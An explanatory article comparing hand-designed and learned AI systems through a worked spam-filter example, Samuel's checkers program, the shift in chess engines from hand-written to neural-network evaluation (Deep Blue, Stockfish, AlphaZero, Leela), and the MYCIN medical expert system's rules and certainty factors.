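# Are today's AI systems much better than earlier ones? Hand-designed programs and learned systems compared

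## What separates a hand-designed program from a learned system

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do things for which people ordinarily need intelligence, such as playing chess or diagnosing an illness. Research began in the 1950s, and for several decades most AI programs were hand-designed. People studied a task, decided how a machine should do it, and wrote down the rules and numbers it would use. Most of the prominent systems of the 2020s are learned systems. Their makers set up a procedure that adjusts a large collection of numbers through examples or practice, and those numbers determine most of what the system does. Hybrid systems, which combine hand-designed and learned parts, are also common.

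Whether today's AI systems are much better than earlier ones depends on what "better" means and on what changed between the two kinds. Hand-designed programs and learned systems differ in where their steps, and the numbers in those steps, came from. The difference is easy to exaggerate, because both kinds carry out algorithms. An algorithm is a definite sequence of steps that leads from an input to an output, such as long division. A spam filter small enough to work out on paper can illustrate the difference.

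### One spam filter, built two ways

Suppose a programmer wants to keep junk mail out of an inbox. To design a filter by hand, the programmer reads some junk mail, notices the word "lottery", and writes a rule that moves a message to the junk folder if it contains that word and the sender is not in the address book. When an aunt writes from a new address about the village lottery, the rule blocks her message, and the programmer adds an exception. A serious hand-designed filter might have hundreds of rules and exceptions, but anyone can learn why it blocked a message by finding the rule responsible.

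The learned filter starts from a list of words with one number attached to each, the word's weight. These weights are its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. To judge a message, the filter adds up the weights of the listed words that occur in it and turns the total, z, into a probability that the message is spam:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. The probability is 0.50 when the total is 0, close to 1 when the total is large and positive, and close to 0 when it is large and negative. Every weight starts at 0, so the untrained filter gives every message a probability of 0.50.

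Training is the automatic adjustment of the parameters to reduce a measured error or raise a reward. A usual measure of error for this filter is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, which is 0.69 when that probability is 0.50 and shrinks towards 0 as the probability approaches 1. Write y = 1 for spam and y = 0 for legitimate mail. A little calculus shows that the slope of the error with respect to the weight of any word in the message is p − y. One training step, called a gradient step, moves the weight against that slope:

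new weight = old weight − learning rate × (p − y)

The programmer picks the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Suppose it is 1, and the first training message is spam in which "lottery" is the only listed word. The filter gives 0.50, the right answer is 1, and the slope is −0.5, so the weight for "lottery" rises from 0 to 0.5. The filter now gives the same message 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or 0.62, and the error has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47. A second spam message with the word raises the weight to 0.88 and the probability to 0.71. The filter then gives the aunt's legitimate letter 0.71, but the right answer is 0, so the weight drops to 0.17.

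With many messages and smaller steps, the weight stops swinging widely. If nine in ten messages containing "lottery" are spam, and no other listed word helps distinguish spam from legitimate mail among them, the weight ends up near 2.2 without anyone choosing that value, because a total of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.90. A message with ten listed words changes ten weights at once. The weight of an ordinary word such as "Tuesday" also needs no decision from a programmer, and it tends to stay small because spam pushes it up and legitimate mail pushes it back down.

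### What people write, and what they leave to training

People still design much of a learned spam filter. They choose its architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that contains the parameters. In this filter, the architecture adds up one weight per word. They also choose the objective, in this case the error to reduce, write the training procedure, and collect the messages and mark each one as spam or not. All of these choices shape the result. For example, if the collection contains no honest letters about lotteries, the filter will not learn to let such letters through, however long it trains.

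The same division of labour holds for much larger systems. A neural network consists of many small calculating units, called nodes or neurons, arranged in layers. A typical node does roughly what the whole spam filter does. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the total through a simple function. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The spam filter weighs each word separately, so it can treat "lottery" as harmless next to "village" only by making "village" count in a message's favour everywhere. A network with a middle layer can contain a node that responds to the two words together, and training can produce that node even if nobody thought of the combination. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence on AI, the main contrast between deep learning (training networks of many layers) and hand-coding is that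 training discovers the network's patterns in the data. In a network for images, early layers may come to detect edges, which deeper layers combine into shapes as complex as faces.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Each training step adjusts the network's weights so that the word or fragment that actually came next gets a higher probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve tasks, using examples chosen for that purpose or rewarding some outputs and penalising others.

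AI products usually contain more than a model. GPT-5, for instance, is an OpenAI model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Developers may also add filters that block harmful text, or "scaffolding", extra software that lets a model plan and use tools. People wrote much of this surrounding code by hand, so many products that seem to be purely learned systems are hybrids of learned and hand-designed parts.

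The essay *Software 2.0* (2017), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, calls programs made of explicit instructions "Software 1.0" and programs made of network weights "Software 2.0". In Software 1.0, each line a programmer writes helps to pick out one program from all the possible ones. In Software 2.0, the programmer sets a goal for the program's behaviour and the computer searches for a program that meets it. Karpathy described coding directly in weights as "kind of hard"; networks at the time typically had millions of them.

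### "It is all just algorithms"

A sceptic may reply that learned systems are not new in kind, because a trained network is a sequence of instructions that a machine executes, and so is an if-then rule. Tomas Petricek's *Is deep learning a new kind of programming* (2020) takes this point seriously and answers it by looking at what people do with programs, which includes running them. The sceptic is right about execution, where Petricek found hardly any difference. A program takes an input, calculates, and gives an output, however it was made.

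A programmer writes the logic of an ordinary program and tunes its constants, whereas a network gets its numbers by training on sample data. To understand an ordinary program, people can study the code or ask whoever wrote it. With great effort, they can also prove that it matches a specification. Petricek noted that for a deep network, one can check that the machine does the arithmetic correctly, but it is much harder to prove anything about what the arithmetic achieves.

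His contrast on understanding is a little too simple, as he partly concedes. Large conventional programs are also hard to understand. Someone once knew why each line was there, but that person may have left the company years ago. Some learned systems, meanwhile, are easy to explain. The spam filter's weight is 2.2 because that is the number that converts to 90 per cent. Petricek gives decision trees (learned sequences of yes-or-no questions) as another case that people can follow. Learned systems become harder to understand as they grow and gain layers. In a network where each node feeds every node in the next layer, the number of routes from input to output multiplies with each layer. Three layers of 100 nodes allow a million routes, and ten layers allow 10^20. Researchers can so far trace only parts of what happens inside large networks.

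The claim that "it is all just algorithms" is therefore true, but it holds whether a person or a training procedure fixed the steps, and regardless of how well the steps work.

### Samuel's checkers program

Machine learning also long predates the current excitement about it. Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described an IBM 704 program that improved by playing. Samuel complained that ordinary programming required people to spell out every method "in minute and exact detail", which took time and money.

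To choose a move, the program looked several moves ahead and gave each resulting position a score. It then worked backwards, on the assumption that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum of features of the position, such as how freely each side could move. Samuel supplied 38 features besides the count of pieces. The program used 16 of them at a time, dropped those that seemed to contribute least, and set the weight of each, including whether it counted for or against a position. (In Samuel's paper the features are "parameters" and the weights are "coefficients", which can confuse a modern reader.)

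Nobody had marked each position with a right answer, as someone had marked the spam, so Samuel used the look-ahead to measure error. Suppose the program had scored a position at 3, and at its next turn a search several moves deep gave 7. The deeper search is more reliable, so the earlier score was probably too low, and the features that had counted in the program's favour should have counted for more. Samuel had two versions of the program play each other. Alpha adjusted its weights as it played, while Beta kept its weights fixed for the whole game. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. When Alpha had received a set number of black marks for losing, usually three, the program reduced Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero, to get it out of what was presumably a dead end.

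Samuel's checkers program played extremely poorly in the first seven games of its first test. Fairly good amateurs who tried it between the fifteenth and twenty-first games found it "tricky but beatable", and by the twenty-eighth it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. It still could not win an endgame with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel concluded that eight to ten hours of machine time could be enough for a program to learn to play better than the person who wrote it.

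Samuel still fixed much of the program by hand. Training never changed the term for piece advantage, because that term defined the program's goal. Samuel observed that if its sign were reversed, the program would only learn to play better "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces. The program also could not invent features, and he knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. He added some features that combined two simpler ones, but pairing all 27 of his simple features would have taken 1,404 extra terms, so he used only a small fraction of them. The middle layers of a neural network now combine features, and training finds the combinations.

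The programs described so far differ in how much their makers left to training:

| Program | What it takes into account | How much each thing counts | What it aims at |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then spam filter | People choose | People choose | People choose |
| Word-weight spam filter | People choose the list of words | Training sets every weight | People choose |
| Samuel's checkers program | People supply the list; the program selects from it | Training sets all weights except that for piece advantage | People choose |
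| Deep neural network | Training forms most features, within an architecture that people choose | Training sets the weights | People choose the objective and the data |

Samuel's program was also weaker than its reputation suggested. It won a publicised game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which reproduces an account by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, Nealey had not won the state title at that point, and he lost through an elementary mistake. He won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the two contenders for the world championship played four games each against the program and won all eight. In his 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported that the program was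 greatly improved but "still unable to outplay checker masters". Yet the belief that computers had solved checkers lasted for decades, and in 1992 a Canadian funding official cited it to Schaeffer as a reason for having turned down his research on the game. By then Schaeffer's own program, Chinook, had qualified to play for the human world championship. Its makers had programmed its knowledge by hand, and it played better than Samuel's earlier learned system.

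The usual history of AI has three stages, but they overlap heavily. Symbolic systems, which used facts and rules written by people, dominated from the 1950s into the 1980s. The best-known commercial kind was the expert system, a program that draws conclusions from rules collected from human specialists. In the 1990s and 2000s, statistical systems took over much of the field. People typically chose the features and the weights were calculated from data, as in a spam filter that gives each word a weight. Deep learning spread in the 2010s, when networks with many layers, trained on far more data and with faster chips, began to learn their own features. Most current language models use the transformer, an architecture from 2017 with a mechanism for picking out the parts of the input that matter most to one another. Neural networks, however, date back to the symbolic stage. The psychologist Frank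 Rosenblatt published his perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958, a year before Arthur Samuel's paper on machine learning in checkers.

### Four meanings of "better"

The simplest meaning of "better" is a higher score on the same task. Researchers measure this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Comparing systems across decades is difficult because old and new systems have seldom been tested on the same benchmark. A score can also overstate a model's ability if the questions were in its training data, just as an exam score can if the student saw the questions in advance. The most convincing evidence comes from testing the old and new systems on the same tasks under the same conditions.

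A system can also be better because it reaches the same score with less computing power, in training or in use. A table of scores may not show this kind of progress, and better answers can require more computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares two answers to a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that replied directly gave "sugar cube". A model that first produced a long series of intermediate steps considered pencils and candles before arriving at the coffee bean, a better answer that took more computing power.

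Range is a separate matter. A narrow system, such as a chess program or a spam filter, does one thing, while a general-purpose system can summarise a contract, translate a letter and write code. Samuel wrote in 1959 that the neural-network approach ought to lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that practical ones were a long way off. He said his own method already worked but needed reprogramming for every new application. A general-purpose system may still do worse than a narrow one at the narrow one's task.

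A score may fail to capture whether a system does reliable or useful work. Suppose two filters each sort 1,000 messages, half of them spam. The first lets 40 pieces of spam through and blocks no real messages, so it is right 96 per cent of the time. The second lets only 5 pieces of spam through but blocks 15 real messages, so it is right 98 per cent of the time. The second filter scores higher on a benchmark that counts correct answers, but most people would rather have the first if one of those 15 messages might be a job offer.

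## Chess: a hand-written evaluation replaced by a learned one

Old and new chess programs are easy to compare because they can play each other under the same conditions, and the rules settle who won. Chess also offers a rarer kind of evidence, a comparison between two versions of one program that differ in only one part. Stockfish is a free chess program maintained by volunteers. In August 2020 its developers built a version that replaced a hand-written part with a learned one and left the rest unchanged. They then played the two versions against each other 60,000 times.

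### How a chess program picks a move

A chess program, or engine, has two main parts, a search and an evaluation. The search plays out possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. It can rarely follow a line of play to the end of the game, so it stops partway and the evaluation scores the position it has reached. Scores are usually measured in pawns, so +1 means that White stands about as well as if it had an extra pawn and everything else were equal.

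The engine then works backwards from these numbers, as Samuel's checkers program did. Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black's best reply to A leaves White 0.3 of a pawn ahead. The engine then looks at B, and the first reply it tries wins a knight for Black, leaving White at −3. It can now drop B without looking at Black's other replies. Some of them may be better for White, but Black does not have to play them, so B is worth at most −3. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never makes the engine miss a better move. It saves the most work when the engine tries strong moves first, so engines contain a lot of code for guessing which moves are strong.

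*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the other components of Stockfish 8, a 2016 version. Some of these rely on shortcuts that can fail. For example, if a player would be doing well enough even after passing a turn, the engine stops searching there, on the assumption that some real move is at least as good. This assumption fails in the rare positions where every move does harm, so the program uses simple tests to avoid applying the shortcut to them.

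Stockfish plays out any pending captures before it evaluates a position. If the search stopped just after White's queen took a defended pawn, a count of the pieces would put White a pawn ahead, even though Black could take the queen on the next move. Stockfish also stores the positions it has examined in a "hash table", because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. It can use a book of prepared opening moves, and tables of perfect play for endings with six or sometimes seven pieces.

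### Evaluations that people wrote

In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. It was the first time a computer had won a match against a reigning champion at standard time limits. Deep Blue used 30 computers and 480 specialized chess chips to examine about 200 million positions a second. People wrote the evaluation it used to score positions. Design slides in the archive of Hot Chips, a conference on processors, list three aims for it: put every evaluation term from chess books on the chip, add terms for every known weakness of computer players, and leave a way to attach extra hardware if new weaknesses turned up.

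Stockfish followed much the same plan on ordinary computers. Its hand-written evaluation, which the developers call the classical one, scored a position with a weighted sum of features, as Samuel's program did. The many features included the pieces on each side, where they stood, how freely they could move, pawn structure and king safety. With made-up numbers, a position in which White has an extra pawn (+1.0) and the pair of bishops (+0.3) but an exposed king (−0.5) would score +0.8.

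People chose every feature that this evaluation could use, but they did not set all of its numbers by hand. According to Silver and colleagues, the weights came from a combination of manual and automatic tuning. Volunteers also lend computer time to Fishtest, which plays a changed version of Stockfish against the existing one for tens of thousands of games. The developers keep a change only if the results support it.

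Researchers had been training chess evaluations since the 1990s, with modest success. NeuroChess, a neural network with 175 hand-designed inputs, won 13 per cent of its games against the conventional program GnuChess. KnightCap reached human master level, and in 2016 DeepChess reached strong grandmaster level. None could compete with the best hand-written engines. A neural network takes longer to calculate than a simple weighted sum, so an engine that uses one can't search as far ahead in the same time.

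### AlphaZero and the argument about its match

In December 2017, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented the chess engine AlphaZero. It searched more selectively than Stockfish 8, examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Before each real move, the program simulates many lines of play, favouring moves the network gives a high probability, moves that have done well on average, and moves it has not tried often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that evaluation in the averages for the moves that led there. During training, the program ran 800 simulations before every move.

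Training began with random weights. The researchers supplied the rules but no example games or chess concepts, and the program played against itself. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, which counts as 1, the squared error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the search used 600 of its 800 simulations on one move, training also moves the network's probability for that move towards 0.75. The search looks further ahead than the network does on its own, so its choices tend to be better. The network learns to suggest moves that previously took a search to find, and this improves the next search.

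In test games at one second a move, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. The whole run took nine hours and 44 million games. It was short but used a lot of hardware. DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, known as TPUs, and trained the network on another 64. In a 100-game match against Stockfish at one minute a move, the trained AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

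Chess programmers objected to the match conditions almost immediately. *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*, a chess forum post by Pineta, reproduced a comment by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, who thought the result "not particularly meaningful". Stockfish has code that spends extra time on critical points in a game, and a fixed minute per move made that code useless. Romstad added that the Stockfish version used was a year old and ran on far more processor threads than anyone had properly tested. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) quoted another critic, Collados, who found the time limit odd because nearly all competitions give each player a total time for the whole game.

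Others complained that Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for its hash table. A contributor to the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* calculated that at 70 million positions a second and ten bytes for each, the program would write 700 megabytes a second and overwrite the whole table in little more than a second. He thought 32 or 64 gigabytes would have been right. Another contributor asked whether anybody had measured a benefit from a bigger table. ChessBase, a chess news site, later gave the table's size as 32 megabytes, which would have been a much worse handicap but does not match DeepMind's paper. The forum writer hippke, who has run several experiments with old engines, reports in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) that table size seems to have very little effect on Stockfish's strength. A table that fills up every second or so is an extreme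 case, but the complaint about memory looks weaker than the one about time.

DeepMind largely answered the complaint about time in its full paper. The paper's main match had 1,000 games and gave each side three hours plus 15 seconds a move, chess24 reported. AlphaZero won again. Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine with the same design, and by January 2019 it had also beaten Stockfish 8 in a 100-game match.

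By then, stronger opponents than Stockfish 8 were available. In the Top Chess Engine Championship, a newer Stockfish, still with a hand-written evaluation, beat Leela 50.5 to 49.5 in one final and lost the next 53.5 to 46.5. For a while, the best learned engine and the best hand-written one were about equally strong.

The AlphaZero match is also hard to use as evidence about learning. AlphaZero differed from Stockfish in its evaluation, search and hardware, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed. Silver and colleagues suspected that the search mattered. A network makes occasional large errors, and a search that always follows the best-looking line tends to lead to positions the network has badly overrated. AlphaZero's search averages evaluations over many positions, so the errors partly cancel out. This was a reasonable argument against using neural networks with alpha-beta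 search, but within three years Stockfish had combined the two with great success.

### A network fast enough for Stockfish

The network that Stockfish adopted came from shogi, or Japanese chess. Yu Nasu invented the design in 2018 and called it an "efficiently updatable neural network", or NNUE. It addresses the old problem of speed by taking advantage of how little a chess position changes from one move to the next.

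cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) explains how the early version worked. Each input is the answer to a yes-or-no question about a king and one other piece, such as "Is my king on e1 and my knight on f3?" There are 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece, and ten kinds of other piece (five of one's own and five of the opponent's). That makes 40,960 questions. Another 64 inputs do nothing and are apparently left over from shogi, for a total of 41,024. The network has one such list for White's king and one for Black's, each from that player's side of the board. A position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so nearly all of the answers are "no".

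The first layer of this network works like the spam filter, except that every input has 256 weights instead of one. The program adds up the weights for all the inputs whose answer is "yes", which gives 256 totals for each king.

If White's king is on e1 and a white knight moves from g1 to f3, only two answers in White's list change. The program updates the existing totals by subtracting the 256 weights for a knight on g1 and adding the 256 weights for a knight on f3. If the knight captures a piece, the program also subtracts that piece's set of weights. Adding up the list from scratch would take as many as 30 sets, and multiplying out all 41,024 inputs, including the zeros, would take more than a thousand times as much work as that. When a king moves, every answer that depends on its square changes, so the program has to add up that king's list from scratch.

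The rest of the network is very small, with about 17,500 weights compared with about 10.5 million in the first layer. The 512 totals are limited to the range 0 to 127 and then feed a layer of 32 nodes, another layer of 32, and a single output, which is the score. The network uses only whole-number arithmetic, which ordinary processors do quickly.

The network still slowed Stockfish down, from around 100 million positions a second to 50 million by cp4space's figures. Leela, with its much larger network, searched 40,000. Stockfish's small network also lacks some information that a player would want, such as whether a king may still castle. This matters little, because the search applies the rules exactly as it plays out the moves, and the network only has to quickly estimate the positions where the search stops.

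Training such a network takes millions of positions, each paired with a target score, but nobody knows the true value of most chess positions. The developers had the classical version of Stockfish search each position to a moderate depth, then trained the network to predict the resulting score.

The network could become better than the hand-written evaluation it learned from because its training scores came from that evaluation combined with a search. Suppose White's pieces are all safe for now, but White will lose a rook in three moves whatever it does. The hand-written evaluation alone may give this position a good score, whereas a search finds the loss and gives a bad one. After training on many such positions, the network can give the bad score without searching. Stockfish then runs its usual search on top, using the network's better scores at the end of every line. In 1959, Samuel had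 already used a deeper search to correct a shallower score.

The developers can also repeat the process, using the improved engine to score positions for training the next network. Scoring the positions takes orders of magnitude more computation than the training, because each training example requires a search with thousands of evaluations.

### Sixty thousand games

The Stockfish developers measured the network's effect by playing the new evaluation against the classical one in otherwise identical engines. Each side had ten seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move, on a single processor thread. The version with the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264.

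Chess players measure such differences on the Elo scale, on which the gap between two ratings predicts the score between the players. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected share of the points is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

This is the curve that turned the spam filter's total into a probability, with 10 in place of e and D/400 in place of z. A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.50, and a gap of 400 gives 0.91. To get from a score s back to a gap in rating, one turns the formula round:

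D = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, so the version with the network scored 24,193 + 13,632 = 37,825 points out of 60,000, or 63.0%. The rating gap is 400 × log10(37,825 / 22,175) = 92.77 Elo points, and the developers gave a margin of error of 2.1 points either way. A second test, with 40,000 games, twice as much time and eight threads, gave a gap of 89 Elo points.

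By the same calculation, AlphaZero's score of 64 out of 100 put it about 100 Elo points above Stockfish 8. The two gains look similar, but a 100-game match leaves a margin of error of more than 30 Elo points, and AlphaZero's gain also includes the effects of a different search and different hardware.

The Stockfish test is about as clean as a comparison between a hand-written method and a learned one can be, because both sides had the same search, the same kind of processor and the same amount of time. The network was slower, so the version that used it searched roughly half as many positions, but its better estimates more than made up for this. The 93-point gain already includes the effect of the lower speed.

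Even so, the test compared one network with one hand-written evaluation at fast time limits, so it doesn't rule out a better hand-written evaluation. But developers had been refining the existing one for more than a decade, using Fishtest since 2013, and the network that beat it was one of the first trained for Stockfish.

### From a mixture to a network alone

Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, combined a hand-designed search with a mostly learned evaluation, but it still used the hand-written evaluation in some positions. The developers removed that evaluation from the code in July 2023. The first release without it was Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024, which was up to 27 Elo points stronger than the previous version. It had a second, smaller network for positions where one side was clearly winning.

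The first Stockfish network learned from a hand-written evaluation, but later ones learned from Leela, an engine that copied AlphaZero's method of playing against itself. The developers of Stockfish 18 say they trained on more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela. For Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, they used hundreds of billions of positions and rescored them all with a strong Leela network. Each of the two latest releases beat the one before it by more than 40 Elo points in the developers' best test results.

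People still write Stockfish's search, however, and choose the inputs to its network. Stockfish 18 substantially revised the search, including a method that corrects evaluations using patterns found during the search. It also added network inputs for which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19 removed some of these as redundant, added inputs for pairs of pawns, and dropped the second network because it did badly in some positions. Experts once wrote concepts like threats and pawn structure into the classical evaluation. Now people no longer decide how much a threat or a pair of pawns is worth, and training can combine these inputs in ways that nobody specified.

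| Engine | What people put into the evaluation | What set the numbers | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Terms from chess books, and terms for known weaknesses of computers | Tuning by its makers | Hand-designed |
| Stockfish 8 (2016) | Several kinds of chess concept | Manual and automatic tuning | Hand-designed |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The position, recent moves and facts about the rules | Training on games against itself | Hand-designed, with a network to guide it |
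| Stockfish 12 (2020) | The place of each piece relative to each king, plus the old evaluation for some positions | Training on the scores of searched positions | Hand-designed |
| Stockfish 19 (2026) | The place of each piece, threats and pairs of pawns | Training on positions scored by Leela | Hand-designed |

Humans designed parts of AlphaZero too. DeepMind's researchers chose its search method, gave it the rules, and laid out its inputs and outputs to match the board. They did not give it any advice on how to play well.

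### How good engines became before learning

Computers were already far better than people at chess before learning improved them further. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracked the rating of the best program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018, ending two years before Stockfish adopted its network. The rating rose steadily, and no single jump equaled ten years of ordinary progress. The largest, in 2008, equaled about four years, and part of it came from faster computers that the Swedish testers introduced at the same time as a strong new engine.

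Engines with hand-written evaluations could beat even the best human players after giving them a head start. In August 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then the fifth-ranked player in the world, played four games against Stockfish 5, which played without its opening book and endgame tables. Nakamura had the help of an older engine in two of the games and began with an extra pawn in the other two. Stockfish won each pair of games by 1½ to ½.

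Much of that progress came from faster computers. Running a modern engine at the speed of an old computer is one way to separate the effect of better programs from that of faster machines. In 2020 hippke did this with Stockfish 8, whose evaluation was entirely hand-written. He limited how many positions the engine could examine, played thousands of games between slower and faster versions of it and against older engines, and matched the speeds to those of real processors. At the speed of a good home computer from 1997, Stockfish 8 had a rating of around 3,000 Elo. It reached Kasparov's level, about 2,850, at the speed of a 100-megahertz 486, a desktop chip from 1994.

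Deep Blue needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second to beat Kasparov. Stockfish 8 on a mid-1990s desktop computer would have examined only a few thousand a second. If hippke's estimate is roughly right, better hand-designed software could have beaten Kasparov with a tiny fraction of the calculation. Most of the saving would have come from examining fewer pointless moves, because Stockfish 8 evaluated positions with the same kind of weighted sum that engines had used for decades.

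The estimate needs some caution because nobody played these games on a real 486. The simulated machine had a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of at the time, and the comparison with Kasparov assumes that ratings from games between computers are equivalent to ratings from games between people. But hippke put the error in his figures for computing power at less than 50 per cent, and the gap he found was a factor of 100 or more. In the same kind of test, Leela needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points, because a large network runs poorly on a slow processor. On the computers of the 1990s, a hand-written evaluation might well have been the better choice even if somebody had known how to train a network like Leela's.

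In 2021 hippke ran an old engine on a new computer. He played Rebel 6, from a family of engines that were among the strongest from the 1980s into the 2000s, against a recent Stockfish, which won all 1,000 games. This result is nearly useless for measuring the gap in strength, because the Elo formula divides by zero when the score is 1.000. On a rating list where Rebel ran on a very old machine, the two engines were 1,129 points apart. Even with that gap, Rebel would be expected to score only one or two points in 1,000 games, so the true gap in this match could have been somewhat smaller or very much larger.

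hippke compared two versions of Stockfish, version 3 from 2013 and version 13 from 2021. He found that Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13 to play equally well. Over the same period, processors costing under $1,000 became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. With eight times the computing power, Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points. That is half of the gap between the versions on a public rating list (379 points) and 30 per cent of the gap in the Stockfish project's own tests (631 points), where versions play only one another and differences come out larger. On these figures, better software accounts for between 50 and 70 per cent of the progress. All of the games were very fast, at 30 seconds or less, and hippke had not checked whether slower games would give the same result.

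Stockfish 3 had a hand-written evaluation and Stockfish 13 had a learned one, so the software's share includes both the switch to NNUE and eight years of work on the search. The first network added about 93 points in the project's own tests, roughly a seventh of the 631. The networks improved quickly after that, so learning probably accounts for a larger share by Stockfish 13. That share is still unlikely to be more than half, given how much engines had gained by 2020 from people improving the search and the hand-written evaluation.

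All of these engines are also narrow. AlphaZero's training procedure worked for chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go. A general-purpose language model can suggest a chess move, explain an opening and translate a chess book with the same set of weights. However, it generates a move one fragment at a time, like any other text. Stockfish has hand-written code that generates only legal moves and a search that tests millions of them a second. A language model on its own has neither, so it can propose an illegal move. Developers can give it access to an engine, but the engine then chooses the moves.

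## Medical diagnosis: expert systems against language models

Diagnosis is harder to score than chess, because good doctors disagree about treatment and sometimes only an autopsy reveals the cause of an illness. Researchers have also rarely tested old and new medical programs on the same patients. Two tests still allow a fairly direct comparison, and the expert system did well in both. In the first, from the 1970s, specialists graded the advice of an expert system and of doctors without knowing which was which. In the second, from 2025, researchers gave the same 36 cases to two language models and an expert system begun in the 1980s.

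### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN, an expert system built by a group at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on which drugs to give patients with bacterial infections of the blood and, later, with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A laboratory often needs a day or two to identify the organism responsible, and a very ill patient can't wait that long, so the doctor has to work out the likely organisms from early clues and choose drugs that cover them. Many doctors did this badly; *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a book by the program's makers, cites a 1972 hospital study in which a panel of experts judged only 13 per cent of such prescriptions rational.

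MYCIN's makers kept its medical knowledge separate from the code that applied it. The knowledge consisted mostly of about 450 if-then rules, which the programmers wrote with infectious disease specialists. According to one rule, if an organism is rod-shaped, grows without oxygen and is "gram-negative" (it reacts in a particular way to a laboratory stain), there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

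The program applied these rules backwards, a method called backward chaining. It began with a goal, such as identifying the organism, and looked up every rule with a conclusion about the organism's identity. The *Bacteroides* rule required the organism's shape, so finding the shape became the next goal. If another rule could supply the answer, MYCIN checked that rule's conditions. If no rule could, it asked the doctor. MYCIN therefore asked a question only when it needed the answer for a line of reasoning, though a consultation still took 50 or 60 questions.

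Backward chaining also made MYCIN's reasoning easy to show. A doctor who typed WHY in reply to a question saw the rule that would use the answer, and typing WHY again showed the rule that would use that rule's conclusion. Typing HOW showed the rules MYCIN had used to reach an earlier conclusion.

MYCIN had no medical common sense beyond its rules. Its programmers had to add a rule that male patients are not pregnant, to stop it from asking pointless questions. The computer scientist John McCarthy once deliberately told MYCIN that a sample from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, and it accepted the answer.

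### Certainty factors

The specialists often described evidence with phrases like "suggests" or "lends credence to", so the programmers attached a certainty factor to most of the rules. This is a number from −1 to +1, positive when the evidence supports a conclusion and negative when it counts against it. When two rules with strengths X and Y support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them like this:

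combined certainty = X + Y × (1 − X)

If one rule gives 0.6 and another gives 0.4, the result is 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. The first rule goes 60 per cent of the way to certainty, and the second closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap. The order makes no difference, and the total can never pass 1. MYCIN ignored any conclusion with a total of 0.2 or less. Two rules of 0.1 each come to 0.19, so it ignored an organism supported only by two such rules.

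Conflicting evidence caused more trouble. MYCIN at first totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter by MYCIN's makers, gives an example in which eight or nine rules in favour bring a conclusion to 0.999. A single contrary rule of 0.8 reduces this to 0.199, just below the cut-off, so one rule cancels all the others. In about 1977 the programmers began dividing the difference by 1 minus the smaller total. This changes the result in the example to 0.199 / 0.2, or 0.995, well above the cut-off.

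Certainty factors look like probabilities, but they also reflect how dangerous it would be to miss a diagnosis. The rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. The formula for combining certainty factors also treats each rule as independent evidence. A fever and a high white cell count are partly signs of the same thing, and MYCIN would count the overlap twice unless the people writing the rules allowed for it. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them.

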